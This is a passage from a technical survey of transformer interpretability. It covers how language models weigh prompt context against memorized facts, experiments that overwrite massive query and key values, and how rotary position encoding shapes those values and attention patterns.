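The first two heads opposed the prompt's answer in both settings. The last two opposed it when it came from one sentence and supported it when it came from a passage. (Li and colleagues call all four "context heads", although a head whose removal helps the prompt's answer is a memory head in the usual sense.)

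A head could switch in this way because its input changes even though its matrices are fixed. For example, a head that promotes place names related to whatever it attends to would support "Paris" while it attends to "France", and "London" if a longer passage shifted its attention to "London". Li and colleagues don't establish that this happens in these two heads.

The effects of removing several heads also aren't additive. In the coherent passages, removing the best single head raised the probability of the memorized answer from 0.03 to 0.12, and removing the best three raised it to 0.24. With ten removed, it fell to 0.14, even though removing any one of the ten alone raised it. Changing an early head alters the input to later ones, which may then behave differently. Li and colleagues therefore select heads that help across several kinds of conflict, store their outputs in a first run of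 the model, and add scaled copies of those outputs in a second run. This method steered six models better than earlier methods did.

This result is evidence against a fixed list of context heads and memory heads, at least in Gemma. A head may still favour one source in a given type of prompt. The interventions of 2023 and 2024 worked on particular types of prompt but transferred poorly to other kinds of fact, as expected if a head's role depends on the input.

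### What decides between the prompt and memory

Yu and colleagues also found that a model is more likely to keep its memorized answer if the country is common in the training data. Models gave the false capital more often when it was a rare city than when it was a familiar one. Larger models kept the memorized answer more often.

Fouilhé and colleagues repeated these tests on 31 models in 2026. Larger models still relied more on memory, partly because the smaller Pythia models had not memorized any of the books' authors and so had no memorized answer that could conflict with the context. The effect of frequency appeared in 17 of the 31 models and was absent in Qwen3 14B and 32B, which may have seen even rare countries often enough to remember their capitals well.

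Post-training did not consistently raise or lower models' reliance on memory. On average over six kinds of fact, it lowered that reliance by 13 percentage points in Qwen3 and raised it by 21 points in the instruction-tuned Ministral 3 models. The wording of the prompt could have a larger effect than post-training. In Qwen3 14B, replacing the question with "Of course, the capital of … is" changed the share of memorized answers by as much as 95 points.

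A coherent passage supporting the false answer made that answer more probable in all 31 models. But the effect doesn't have to come from persuasive evidence. When Fouilhé and colleagues inserted about 128 tokens on plant cells between the false statement and the question, the share of answers that Pythia 2.8B took from the prompt rose from 29 to 93 percent. The same text lowered that share by up to 28 points in some Qwen3 models and up to 39 points in some Ministral models.

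Commercial models almost always follow a document given on its own. Jeripity Venkata (2026), in *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict*, gave five models a false statement about a film, book or similar subject and then asked about it. Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash followed the statement 98 to 99 percent of the time. When the conversation already contained the model's own earlier answer to the question, the figure dropped to 85 percent for Claude and 84 percent for GPT-5.5. The second test also introduced the statement with "New source disagrees", which may partly explain the drop.

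After such a commitment, all five models kept to well-known facts more often than obscure ones. Llama 4 Maverick followed the false statement for 85 percent of the least popular subjects and 54 percent of the most popular. A simple instruction had a larger effect than popularity. The models followed the false statement in nearly 100 percent of cases when told to rely on the document, but in only 6 to 71 percent when told to use their own knowledge. A model's measured preference for context or memory therefore depends on the prompt as well as the model.

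### Feed-forward layers during a conflict

The studies of context heads and memory heads reveal little about what the feed-forward layers do when the prompt contradicts the facts stored in them. According to Jeripity Venkata, earlier causal experiments found that models sometimes ignore a document because feed-forward layers overwrite its content with memorized information, and sometimes because the copying heads lose the content they attended to.

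*Slow to See, Slow to Suppress* (Paraselli, Hua and Pavlick, 2026) examines the first of these problems in models that accept both text and images. Each prompt contained a false fact about a person, building or artwork, followed by that subject's name or picture and a question about it. Gemma 3 12B gave the memorized country of a building in 2 percent of cases when the prompt used the building's name and 83 percent when it used the picture. The gap was much smaller for some models and facts, and Gemma 3 27B had hardly any.

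To explain the gap, the researchers switched off feed-forward layers, five neighbouring ones at a time, at the tokens of the name or picture. With pictures, this moved the models away from the memorized answer and towards the prompt's, but with names it changed little, which suggests that these layers were contributing almost no memorized information there.

In the next experiment, the researchers stopped the name's tokens from attending to the false statement, and the models shifted strongly towards the memorized answer. When they also forced the feed-forward layers at the name to produce the same outputs as in the normal run, most of the shift disappeared. This suggests that attention to the false statement affects the answer largely by changing the feed-forward layers' outputs at the name.

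Switching the layers off hardly moved the models towards memory. It should have done so if those normal outputs had cancelled the shift because they contained the prompt's answer, so they more likely cancelled it because they lacked the memorized one. Paraselli and colleagues give a better explanation, that attention to a conflicting statement suppresses recall before it starts. With a picture, the model takes more layers to identify the subject, so the suppression comes too late.

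Feed-forward neurons in the last layer can also restrain copying, though the known effect is small. *Context Copying Modulation* studies "entropy neurons" in that layer, which change how widely the model spreads its probability over words but have little effect on the words' order. In Phi-1.5, a small Microsoft model, fixing 12 of these neurons at their average activation switched the model to the prompt's answer in 2.5 percent of cases where its original answer had matched neither the prompt nor its memory, compared with 0.3 percent for random neurons. Only 0.4 percent of memorized answers switched to the prompt's answer, compared with 0.2 percent for random neurons, so entropy neurons can't explain why a model usually keeps to its memory.

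### How far the division of labour holds

Attention carries both facts from the context and memorized facts. By design, a fact from another token can reach the answer only through attention. Memorized facts don't come from the feed-forward layers alone. In Ortu and colleagues' experiments, attention contributed more than those layers to the competition between the contextual and memorized answers at the last token, where both arrive.

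Late attention heads can affect which of two conflicting memorized facts a model gives, even when the prompt supports neither. Pham, Borkakoty and Hou (2026), in *Where Knowledge Collides*, trained models on pairs of biographies that contradicted each other, for instance about a person's university, and then asked for the disputed fact. In GPT-2 XL, uncertainty about the answer fell until about layer 40 of 48, then rose again. Replacing the outputs of selected late heads could switch the answer from one memorized university to the other, although this worked less well for real people and events. The researchers found no heads that resolve such conflicts in general.

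The slogan's claim about feed-forward layers has a similar problem. When Jin, Cao and colleagues switched off early feed-forward layers in GPT-2 XL, the model's answers got worse whether it was using its memory or the prompt. A model needs these layers to process the words of a false statement, just as it needs them to recognize "France". Paraselli and colleagues add that recall by feed-forward layers itself depends on the information attention has brought in.

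The division between feed-forward layers and attention best describes where the information comes from. Feed-forward layers supply much of what the model recalls, and attention supplies what it takes from the prompt, but both kinds of answer need both kinds of layer. Damage to queries and keys should therefore hurt recall from the weights as well as the use of context. It could hurt the use of context more, because a head may have to find one name among thousands of tokens in a long document, but a short factual question has only a few tokens to choose from. To show that part of the attention mechanism serves contextual knowledge in particular, an experiment has to rule out this difference in difficulty as the cause.

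## The claim that massive query and key values serve contextual knowledge

In their 2025 study of massive values, Jin and colleagues claim that a few dimensions in the queries and keys, a very small part of the attention mechanism, matter mainly for using the context, and that a model can still recall most of the facts in its weights without them. In their main experiment, they overwrote one entry per head at each token of the prompt. Llama 3 8B could then no longer find a number hidden in 256 tokens of text, but it still judged 88 percent of statements about the locations of cities correctly.

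### When a dimension counts as massive

Jin and colleagues call a query or key dimension massive if its norm over the whole text is more than five times the average for its head, a threshold they chose empirically.

Suppose a head has 127 dimensions with a norm of 1 and one with a norm of 20. The average is 147/128, or about 1.15, so the threshold of five times the average is about 5.7, and the large dimension exceeds it. If its norm were 5, it would not count, because the threshold would then be about 5.2. Because large dimensions also raise the average, at most 25 of the 128 dimensions can be massive at once.

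Such a dimension can dominate the attention score. If the queries and the keys both follow this pattern, with entries spread evenly over the tokens, the large dimension's product is 400 times that of an ordinary dimension. The other 127 dimensions together add at most 127 times an ordinary product, so the large one accounts for at least 76 percent of the score when all the products are positive. When some are negative, the ordinary dimensions partly cancel out and add even less.

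Massive dimensions are rare. Africa (2026), in *Massive Activations in DroPE*, counted them in Llama 2 7B on ten short texts. Despite its title, the post is about queries and keys, not the hidden state. The model has 1,024 attention heads, which together had on average about 1,480 massive dimensions in their queries, 1,500 in their keys and 170 in their value vectors. That is about three for every two heads in the queries and in the keys, and one for every six heads in the value vectors.

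In Llama 2 7B, the massive query and key values clustered at nearly the same dimension numbers across heads. This surprised Jin and colleagues because each head has its own query and key matrices. They found the pattern from the first layer onwards and attribute it to rotary position encoding. In *LongAct*, Ping, Chen and colleagues (2026) saw similar bands in Qwen3 8B. Along the sequence, they found no tokens whose values were consistently large, which is another difference from massive activations.

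### Overwriting the largest entry

Write $X_{i,j,k}$ for the entry of the queries at token $i$, head $j$ and dimension $k$. Jin and colleagues make the replacement

$$X_{i,j,k^*}\leftarrow \mathrm{mean}(X),\qquad k^*=\arg\max_k X_{i,j,k}$$

The intervention replaces the largest query entry in each head at each token with the average over all tokens, heads and dimensions, and leaves the head's other entries unchanged. It does the same to the keys. In a head with 128 dimensions, this changes less than 1 percent of the entries.

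The definition selects dimensions by their norm over the whole text, while the replacement selects the largest entry at each token, whether or not its dimension is massive. The two agree when a head has one massive dimension with the largest entry at every token. The formula also compares signed values, not magnitudes, so if the code follows it literally, a dimension with large negative entries stays unchanged.

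Jin and colleagues intervene only while the model reads the prompt. They wanted to measure the effect on processing the context, and they say that intervening during generation as well would damage the model's basic ability to produce language. But the model keeps the prompt's keys in memory and reuses them for each new token, so the altered keys can still affect what it writes.

A made-up head shows how the replacement could stop a model from finding something in a text. Suppose the query at the end of the prompt has the value 12 in a massive dimension. The key at the token it needs has the value 14 there, the keys at 120 other tokens have 8, and the remaining dimensions favour no token. Leaving out rotation, the needed token's scaled score is higher than the others by

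$$\frac{12\times(14-8)}{\sqrt{128}}\approx 6.4$$

so it receives 83 percent of the attention. After the replacement, the massive dimension adds the same amount to every score. The needed token then gets 1/121 of the attention, less than 1 percent.

As a control, the researchers overwrote the smallest entries in each head at each token with the same average, varying the number of entries from 1 to 20.

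### Tests of context and memory

Jin and colleagues used the instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2 9B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Their contextual tests include 1,000 school mathematics problems from GSM8K, algebra problems from AQUA-RAT, and 1,000 film reviews from IMDB that the model has to label positive or negative. In the passkey tests, the model has to repeat a number hidden among sentences such as "The grass is green." The shortest version has up to 128 tokens and a six-digit number, and the longest has up to 1,024 tokens and a passkey of length 48.

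The parametric tests require facts that the prompt doesn't supply. Cities consists of 1,496 statements to judge true or false, like "The city of Tokyo is in Japan." For the other four topics, a language model wrote yes-or-no questions, such as whether Diego Rivera was a famous Mexican muralist. Another model and human reviewers checked them, and the researchers kept 200 per topic.

Each cell in the table gives the accuracy of the intact model, the control and the model with its largest entries overwritten, in percent.

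| Test | Gemma 2 9B | Llama 3 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Contextual** | | | |
| GSM8K | 81.3 / 81.6 / 15.1 | 76.9 / 77.4 / 4.0 | 86.6 / 85.4 / 16.1 |
| AQUA-RAT | 63.8 / 65.6 / 16.5 | 53.5 / 53.9 / 9.7 | 56.7 / 57.3 / 19.7 |
| IMDB | 94.7 / 97.4 / 1.8 | 95.4 / 95.4 / 11.0 | 96.8 / 97.6 / 6.5 |
| Passkey, 128 tokens | 100 / 100 / 2 | 100 / 100 / 9 | 100 / 100 / 9 |
| Passkey, 256 tokens | 100 / 100 / 0 | 100 / 100 / 0 | 100 / 100 / 1 |
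| Passkey, 1,024 tokens | 100 / 100 / 0 | 100 / 100 / 0 | 100 / 100 / 0 |
| **Parametric** | | | |
| Cities | 99.7 / 99.6 / 76.4 | 99.4 / 99.4 / 88.2 | 97.7 / 97.5 / 81.5 |
| Sports | 91.0 / 91.0 / 73.5 | 95.0 / 94.5 / 74.5 | 95.0 / 94.0 / 74.0 |
| Art | 84.0 / 84.0 / 68.0 | 93.5 / 93.0 / 64.0 | 96.0 / 96.5 / 69.5 |
| Technology | 81.0 / 81.5 / 72.0 | 92.5 / 92.5 / 74.9 | 90.0 / 90.0 / 71.0 |
| Celebrity | 92.5 / 92.5 / 82.0 | 95.0 / 95.5 / 73.0 | 93.5 / 93.5 / 71.0 |

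Accuracy fell much more on the contextual tests than on the parametric ones, and the pattern was nearly the same in models from three developers. Average accuracy fell from 88–90 percent to 6–9 percent on the six contextual tests, and from 90–95 percent to 73–75 percent on the five parametric tests. Guessing alone gets about half of the parametric questions right. Losses on individual parametric tests ranged from 9 to 30 percentage points, so recall from the weights also suffered.

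The control lowered accuracy by at most 1.2 points on any test. The researchers report that when they overwrote up to 20 of the smallest entries in Qwen, accuracy stayed above 90 percent on IMDB, between 51 and 57 percent on AQUA-RAT, and between 75 and 85 percent on GSM8K. Overwriting one large entry therefore does far more damage than overwriting 20 small ones, so the number of altered entries can't explain the result.

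The passkey tests are the best evidence that the models lost the ability to use the context. A model can repeat a six-digit number without reasoning or understanding the surrounding sentences, and the intact models never failed, even with 1,024 tokens. By the usual measure of difficulty, the passkey tests were easier for them than the questions about sports or art. This partly answers the objection that scores on contextual tests fall more because those tests are harder, although a perfect score doesn't show how much disturbance a model can tolerate before it fails the task.

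In a smaller test, the model read that A > B and B > C and had to choose the relation between A and C. Stored facts can't help with such a question. Overwriting the massive values reduced accuracy from 0.77 to 0.03 in Qwen 2.5 7B and from 0.59 to 0.12 in Mistral 7B.

### Other replacement values

Writing the average into a query or key might itself be harmful, so Jin and colleagues repeated the contextual tests on Llama 3 8B with zero and with the minimum instead.

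| The largest entry becomes | GSM8K | AQUA-RAT | IMDB | Passkey, 128 tokens | Passkey, 256 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The mean | 4.0% | 9.7% | 11.0% | 9% | 0% |
| Zero | 1.6% | 8.1% | 13.4% | 8% | 0% |
| The minimum | 2.7% | 9.3% | 10.8% | 9% | 0% |

The same replacements again had little effect when applied to the smallest entries. The largest loss was on GSM8K, where accuracy fell from 76.9 to 75.2 percent with the minimum as the replacement value.

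The Gemma tests also included the maximum as a replacement value. GSM8K accuracy was between 14.3 and 15.2 percent with each of the four replacements, and IMDB accuracy was about 2 percent. Writing in the maximum did as much harm as writing in zero, even though it doesn't make the entry any smaller. One possible explanation is that each method writes the same number at every token. In the made-up head, the query matched the right token because that token's key had the value 14 where the others had 8. Setting them all to 0 or all to 14 removes that difference. If this is what happens in real models, the information is in how a massive dimension varies from token to token, and the dimension's size makes those variations matter.

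### A false premise

If massive values help a model use context, a model without them should be hard to mislead through the prompt. Jin and colleagues tested this by adding contradictory statements to questions from Cities. In one prompt, they falsely stated that New York now belongs to the United Kingdom, then asked whether it is still in the United States. They counted the answer from the model's memory as correct.

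Intact Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B answered about half of the yes-or-no questions correctly, roughly the same as guessing. Both did clearly better when their massive values were overwritten. Jin and colleagues infer that the disrupted models could no longer process the misleading statement and relied on their parametric knowledge instead.

This result matters to their case because the intervention raised accuracy, while general damage to a model's abilities would normally lower it. Similarly, when Paraselli and colleagues stopped a subject's name from attending to a false statement, the models shifted towards the memorized answer. Overwriting the massive values could have a similar effect if the heads need those values to find the statement.

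### Quantization

Quantization stores a model's numbers with fewer bits, for example 4 instead of 16, to save memory. Each group of numbers shares a scale, so a single very large number widens the gaps between the values the group can store, and the small numbers in the group lose most of their precision.

Jin and colleagues compared three quantization methods on Llama 3 8B to see whether protecting large values also protects the use of context. *SmoothQuant* (2022) describes a way to make large activations easier to store by moving part of their size into the weights. Dividing an activation channel by a number $s$ and multiplying the matching weights by $s$ leaves their product unchanged. The method chooses

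$$s=\frac{(\max|X|)^{\alpha}}{(\max|W|)^{1-\alpha}}$$

where $X$ is the activation channel, $W$ is the set of weights that multiply it, and $\alpha$ is usually 0.5. If the largest activation is 16 and the largest weight is 1, then $s$ is 4. After rescaling, both maxima are 4, so neither side has an extreme outlier.

*AWQ* (2023) compresses only the weights. Because some weights matter much more than others, it rescales channels to reduce the rounding error on the important ones, which it identifies by the size of the activations they multiply. GPTQ also compresses only the weights. It uses an approximation of how rounding errors affect a layer's output and doesn't treat channels with large activations differently.

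With AWQ and SmoothQuant, the model did well on both kinds of test. With GPTQ, its accuracy fell to about 75 percent of normal on GSM8K and AQUA-RAT but stayed about the same on Cities, Sports and Celebrity. Jin and colleagues take this as additional evidence that massive values support contextual knowledge, because GPTQ is the only one of the three methods that doesn't protect them.

This support is indirect, however. AWQ and SmoothQuant rescale the channels that enter a weight matrix. For the matrices that produce queries and keys, these are channels of the normalized hidden state, so the methods don't directly protect the large dimensions of the queries and keys. In addition, the two tests where GPTQ hurt performance are both mathematical, and a small rounding error can spoil a calculation of several steps even when the model can still read the problem.

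Large key dimensions matter more directly to engineers who compress the key and value vectors that a model stores while generating text. *OScaR* (2026), which presents a compression method, reports that outlier channels appear mainly in keys and queries and are much weaker in values. It associates these channels with failures under extreme compression. This supports the view that the large dimensions are important, but not that they matter more for facts given in the context than for facts stored in the model's weights.

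### Later experiments by other researchers

Africa repeated part of the disruption experiment on Llama 2 7B, replacing the top dimension in each head with the mean.

| Test | Questions | Intact | Disrupted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passkey | 20 | 100% | 0% |
| IMDB | 100 | 44% | 5% |
| Cities | 200 | 89.5% | 57.5% |
| Sports | 100 | 60% | 52% |

The passkey result is the same as in the original study. The other results are harder to interpret because this older model was already weak on two of the tests. It labelled fewer than half of the film reviews correctly, and it was not far above guessing on Sports, so it had little parametric accuracy to lose on that test. On Cities, its accuracy fell by 32 percentage points, compared with 11 for Llama 3 8B.

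Ping and colleagues tested Qwen3 8B on longer texts, using LongBench v2, a set of 503 multiple-choice questions about long documents. They overwrote either the largest or the smallest 30 percent of the entries in queries and keys with the overall average. The model answered 108 questions correctly with the smallest entries overwritten and none with the largest overwritten. In the example they print, the model with its largest entries overwritten produced an endless string of threes. Overwriting the smallest entries, which served as the control, also lowered the score, since they list the official version of Qwen3 8B at 33.6 percent, or 169 questions.

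They then asked whether large dimensions are also the best place to improve a model's use of long texts. They trained Qwen3 models with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for right answers. In the query and key matrices, training could change only some rows, each of which produces one dimension of one head. All other weights could change. The table gives accuracy on LongBench v2.

| Rows of the query and key matrices that could change | Qwen3 8B | Qwen3 4B |
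|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 27.0% | 25.7% |
| All rows | 32.8% | 30.4% |
| The 30% with the largest dimensions | 36.7% | 34.2% |
| The 30% with the smallest dimensions | 29.8% | 30.2% |
| Random rows | 28.6% | 29.0% |

Training the rows for the largest dimensions worked best in both models. The lead over training all rows is about 20 questions out of only 503, so it could be due to chance. In the 8B model, the lead over training random rows is twice as large and more convincing.

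Ping and colleagues explain the gain partly by citing Jin and colleagues' claim about contextual knowledge. But they select more dimensions than can hold massive values in the original sense. Thirty percent of a 128-dimensional head is 38 dimensions, and at most 25 can exceed five times the average. The method also helped on short tasks. Compared with training all rows, it raised the 8B model's accuracy from 78.1 to 80.1 percent on GSM8K and from 69.5 to 73.2 percent on HumanEval, a set of programming problems. On TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, the gain was only about half a point. Ping and colleagues conclude that their method improves reinforcement learning in general, not just for long texts.

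### The conclusion in the researchers' own terms

Jin and colleagues state their conclusion more strongly in some places than in others. In the title, they call massive values "the key" to understanding contextual knowledge. In the abstract, they write that these values "play a critical role in interpreting contextual knowledge", as opposed to retrieving parametric knowledge. In the closing section, they say only that the values' influence on parametric knowledge "is limited". This weaker claim better fits the losses of 9 to 30 points.

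They also suggest that the difference arises because the slow-turning dimensions that contain the massive values carry little information about position and mainly encode the meaning of the text. On this account, a model that loses the massive values can still match a short question with a fact in its weights, but it can no longer work out what a passage means. They therefore recommend that anyone who compresses a model preserve its massive values if it has to reason or work from documents.

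## The view that massive query and key values are products of rotary position encoding

Overwriting massive values shows that a model needs them for many tasks, but not what they compute. Their location is more informative because, in a model with rotary position encoding (RoPE), every query and key dimension belongs to a pair that rotates at a known speed that limits what the pair can be useful for.

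### Models with and without RoPE

Jin and colleagues plotted the queries, keys and values of a range of models and looked for bands, which are large values in nearly the same dimensions of every head. They found bands in the queries and keys of Llama 2 and 3, Qwen 2 and 2.5, Gemma 1 and 2, Mistral, Phi-3, Falcon3 and GPT-NeoX, and in two models that also process images. All of these models use RoPE. They found no bands in GPT-2, GPT-Neo, OPT or Jamba, which don't use RoPE, or in any model's value vectors, which RoPE doesn't rotate.

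The bands also come in pairs. In the plots, a cluster of large dimensions in the first half of the head has a counterpart in the second half. Jonasson (2025), in *Rotary Outliers and Rotary Offset Features in Large Language Models*, found the same two bands in Phi-1, a small Microsoft model. Many implementations of RoPE rotate dimension 50 of a 128-dimensional head together with dimension 114, dimension 51 with 115, and so on. Nothing else in an attention head connects these dimensions, so the pairing is the most specific evidence that RoPE is involved.

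The bands look much the same before and after rotation. Rotation doesn't change a pair's length, so the large values must come from the trained weights that compute the queries and keys. *Deconstructing Positional Information* (Gu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) suggests how this could happen. If one pair's speed proves useful early in training, its rows in the query and key matrices receive most of the updates and grow, while the other pairs stay undertrained. Massive values would then be a by-product of learning with RoPE. The paper offers this as a theoretical remark and doesn't test it on massive values. It also doesn't explain why the slow pairs in particular should grow.

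The comparison between models is weaker than it appears, because the models differ in much more than RoPE. GPT-2, GPT-Neo and OPT are older designs, and Jamba has only one attention layer for every seven Mamba layers, which don't use attention. GPT-Neo and GPT-NeoX are the closest match, since the research group EleutherAI trained both on the same dataset, but GPT-NeoX is at least seven times larger. A clean test would be to train the same design with and without RoPE and compare the queries and keys.

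A missing band also doesn't prove that a model lacks large values. Without RoPE, the numbering of dimensions within a head is arbitrary. For any orthogonal matrix $A$,

$$(Aq)\cdot(Ak)=q\cdot k$$

so a model can mix the dimensions of its queries and keys without changing a single attention score. Suppose a key has a component of length 20 in a head with 64 dimensions. If the component lies along one dimension, that dimension has an entry of 20. If it is spread evenly over all 64, each entry is 2.5 and no dimension stands out. RoPE takes away this freedom, because mixing dimensions from different pairs would disrupt the rotation. It could therefore line up large components across heads even if models without RoPE had equally large ones. The comparison shows more clearly that RoPE determines where the large values are than that it makes them large.

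Jin and colleagues place the bands in the slow-turning pairs in their main text, but in their appendix they describe them as lying in "high-frequency regions" in Llama, Qwen and the image model LLaVA. The main text is probably right, since two other sets of measurements show most of the large values in slow-turning pairs.

### Slow pairs as channels for meaning

Barbero and colleagues averaged the length of each pair's piece of the query and key over ten Shakespeare quotations in Gemma 7B. The slow pairs had by far the largest average lengths. Prompts in Italian and Chinese, Python code and additions of large numbers gave very similar patterns. In Llama 3.1 8B, the bands start at pairs that turn about 0.0003 radians per token, compared with 0.0006 in Gemma. Llama's rotary base is 50 times larger, so pairs with speeds in this range are in a different part of the head than in Gemma, and the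 bands are there too.

Barbero and colleagues explain the pattern by how distance affects a match. A head that detects earlier mentions of France should do so whether they are 10 or 1,000 tokens back, and only a slow pair's contribution stays nearly the same over that range. They suspect that the model therefore learns to use the slow pairs for meaning and to shrink most of the others towards zero. This would also help explain why the large dimensions pass the test for massive values. The test compares each dimension with the average of its head, so some dimensions can pass without growing if most of the others shrink.

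They also prove that such a channel can't stay reliable over unlimited distances. If a query and a key point the same way in the slowest pair of Llama 2, the pair's contribution falls to zero at about 13,600 tokens and is most negative at about 27,200. A pair that keeps turning eventually comes close to every angle. In a long enough text, the relevant token can therefore be at a distance where its contribution is negative, or an irrelevant token at one where its contribution is positive. The theorem covers a head with a single pair, and the length required may be far greater than that of the texts a model is built for.

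If the slow pairs carry meaning, a model shouldn't need to rotate them. Barbero and colleagues tested this by training versions of Gemma 2B from scratch on texts of up to 8,192 tokens. The table gives each version's perplexity (lower is better) on two datasets.

| Pairs without rotation | Wikipedia | FlanV2 (instructions) |
|---|---|---|
| None (ordinary RoPE) | 4.463 | 6.443 |
| Slowest quarter | 4.441 | 6.442 |
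| Fastest quarter | 4.459 | 6.468 |
| Slowest three quarters | 4.530 | 6.511 |
| All | 4.859 | 6.643 |

Leaving the slowest quarter of the pairs unrotated improved perplexity slightly on Wikipedia and made almost no difference on FlanV2, so a model of this size can do without these rotations at this length. This doesn't show that the pairs carry meaning, because a pair with some other function might not need rotation either. Barbero and colleagues compared the models' perplexity but not their queries and keys, so we also can't tell whether the bands weaken without RoPE.

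### Slow pairs as offsets

Jonasson proposes a different function, which is to lower the attention scores of distant tokens. To find it, he replaced the individual queries and keys of a head with their averages over all tokens. For pair $i$, let $\bar q_i$ and $\bar k_i$ be the averages, and let $\phi_i$ be the counterclockwise angle from the first to the second before rotation. At a distance of $p$ tokens, the query has turned by $\theta_i p$ relative to the key, so the pair contributes

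$$d_i(p)=\lVert\bar q_i\rVert\,\lVert\bar k_i\rVert\cos(\phi_i-\theta_i p)$$

(The paper has a plus sign in the cosine, but its bound on the angle follows only with a minus.) Jonasson calls the pair a rotary offset feature if its contribution is lower at every distance up to the context length $N$ than at distance zero.

This definition limits the pair's speed. After a full turn of $2\pi$ radians, the contribution is back at its starting value, so the pair must not complete a turn within the context:

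$$\theta_i N<2\pi,\qquad\text{or}\qquad \theta_i<\frac{2\pi}{N}$$

For Llama 2 7B, $N$ is 4,096 and the limit is 0.00153 radians per token. If we number its 64 pairs from 0, as Jonasson does, pair $i$ turns $10000^{-i/64}$ radians per token. Pair 45 turns 6.31 radians over the whole context, just more than a full turn of 6.28, and pair 46 turns 5.46. So pairs 46 to 63 qualify, which is 18 of the 64, or 28 percent.

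The definition also limits the angle. If $\phi_i$ is between 0 and $\pi$, turning the query first brings it closer to the key, and the contribution rises above its starting value. The angle must therefore be larger than $\pi$. The query then turns away from the key until the two point in opposite directions, and after that it approaches the key from the other side. The contribution returns to its starting value when the remaining angle is $2\pi-\phi_i$, which happens after a turn of $\phi_i-(2\pi-\phi_i)=2\phi_i-2\pi$. The total turn over the context has to be smaller than this, so

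$$\theta_i N<2\phi_i-2\pi,\qquad\text{or}\qquad \phi_i>\pi+\frac{\theta_i N}{2}$$

In Llama 2 7B, the angle must be at least 5.87 radians for pair 46 and 3.38 for pair 63. Slower pairs have a wider range of suitable angles.

Jonasson compared these limits with the pairs whose average key is unusually long. The table uses a length of 9 as the threshold.

| Model | Pairs slow enough | Long average keys | Of these, slow enough | Also at a suitable angle | Suitable or within 0.1 radians |
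|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-1 | 31% | 252 | 99% | 94% | 98% |
| Llama 2 7B | 28% | 730 | 100% | 79% | 94% |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 28% | 464 | 100% | 68% | 94% |

If the long keys in Llama 2 were spread evenly over pairs and angles, only about 9 percent would meet both conditions. (The DeepSeek model shares each rotated key among 16 queries, and the count includes each key 16 times.) The speed limit also fits the bands that Barbero and colleagues found, which start below 0.00077 radians per token. That is the limit for 8,192 tokens, the context length of Gemma 7B and the length at which Meta did most of Llama 3.1's training.

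However, the speed limit doesn't show whether the pairs are used for offsets or meaning, because both functions require slow pairs. The angles are better evidence for offsets. If the pairs mainly matched similar meanings, we would expect the average query and key to point in similar directions or have no consistent relation. Instead, many of the largest average queries and keys point in roughly opposite directions, which lowers the scores of ordinary tokens.

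Jonasson's selection method somewhat favours this result. Keys that point in different directions for different tokens have a short average, even if each key is long. Jin and colleagues' definition of massive values does not require a consistent direction, because it squares the entries before adding them. A pair that encodes meaning by pointing in different directions for different words could therefore count as massive without appearing in Jonasson's table. The selection method also partly explains his finding that pairs with long averages have stable angles.

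### How an offset shapes attention in Phi-1

Jonasson examined one head of Phi-1 in detail. It attends mainly to the current token and the two before it. Of the head's 16 rotary pairs, pair 12 has the longest average query and key, and it turns about 2 radians over the 2,048-token context. The pair's contribution starts at about −35, falls further, then rises partway back.

This contribution is nearly constant at distances of up to about 50 tokens, so it shifts all the scores there equally and has almost no effect on the attention weights. It matters farther back because the faster pairs complete several turns, and at some distances their combined score is nearly the same as for the nearest tokens. Without pair 12, the head would also attend to tokens at those distances.

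To see how strong the effect can be, suppose a pair with similar numbers also turns 0.001 radians per token, its query and key lengths multiply to 70, and the angle between its query and key is 4.2 radians at distance zero. Before scaling, the pair contributes −34 to the score at distance zero and −70 at 1,058 tokens. In a head with 64 dimensions, the difference of 36 lowers the scaled score by 4.5, so a token at that distance receives about 1 percent of the weight it would otherwise get.

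The same pair also creates two attention sinks in this head. Most tokens' keys point away from the average query, but the keys of the end-of-text marker and the first line break point roughly towards it. The pair lowers the scores of all the other tokens, of more than 800 in total, so these two receive a large share of the attention from all later positions.

### The same arrangement in Gemma

Barbero and colleagues describe a head in Gemma 7B that fits both accounts. When the previous token is an apostrophe, the head attends to it, using the fast pairs to recognize the position. Otherwise, it attends to the marker at the start of the text. The largest slow pair in this head turns 0.0002 radians per token. At ordinary tokens, its queries are all close to (−4.1, 11.3) and its keys to (11.2, −3.5). The start marker's key is (−2.5, 1.3). The contributions before rotation are therefore

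$$(-4.1)(11.2)+(11.3)(-3.5)\approx-85.5,\qquad (-4.1)(-2.5)+(11.3)(1.3)\approx 24.9$$

for an ordinary token and for the start marker. The angle between the ordinary query and key is 4.06 radians, and Jonasson's bound for this pair is 3.98, so it qualifies as an offset feature. Rotating the vectors gives its contribution at other distances, here divided by 16, the square root of the head's 256 dimensions.

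| Distance in tokens | Ordinary token | Start marker | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −5.3 | +1.6 | 6.9 |
| 4,096 | −8.8 | +2.1 | 10.9 |
| 8,192 | −6.4 | +1.2 | 7.6 |

A difference of 6.9 gives the start marker about 1,000 times the weight of an ordinary token when the other pairs contribute equally. The difference stays large over the whole context because this pair rotates slowly.

Barbero and colleagues call this pair a semantic channel because it responds to a token's identity, not its position. But the pair separates the start marker from all other tokens, and responds almost identically to "France" and "Italy", so this example doesn't show that massive values encode the content of a passage.

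The training experiment with unrotated pairs helps to distinguish the two functions of an offset. In Gemma 2B, the 28 slowest of the 128 pairs rotate slowly enough to be offset features at a context length of 8,192. Leaving the slowest quarter of pairs unrotated stops all 28 from lowering scores with distance, yet the model did no worse. The model can still use these pairs to separate the start marker from ordinary tokens, because that doesn't require rotation. Lowering the scores of distant tokens is therefore the function that a model can more easily do without or perform in another way.

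### Fixed-distance patterns and the fast pairs

Some heads attend to the token a fixed number of positions back, which appears as a diagonal line, or slash, in a plot of the attention weights. Barbero and colleagues trace such heads in Gemma 7B to the fastest pairs. In *Demystifying the Slash Pattern in Attention*, Cheng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied heads in Gemma 7B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B that give at least 10 percent of their attention, on average, to the token at one fixed distance of less than five tokens. Most of these heads kept their pattern on random tokens, so their pattern doesn't depend on the text's meaning.

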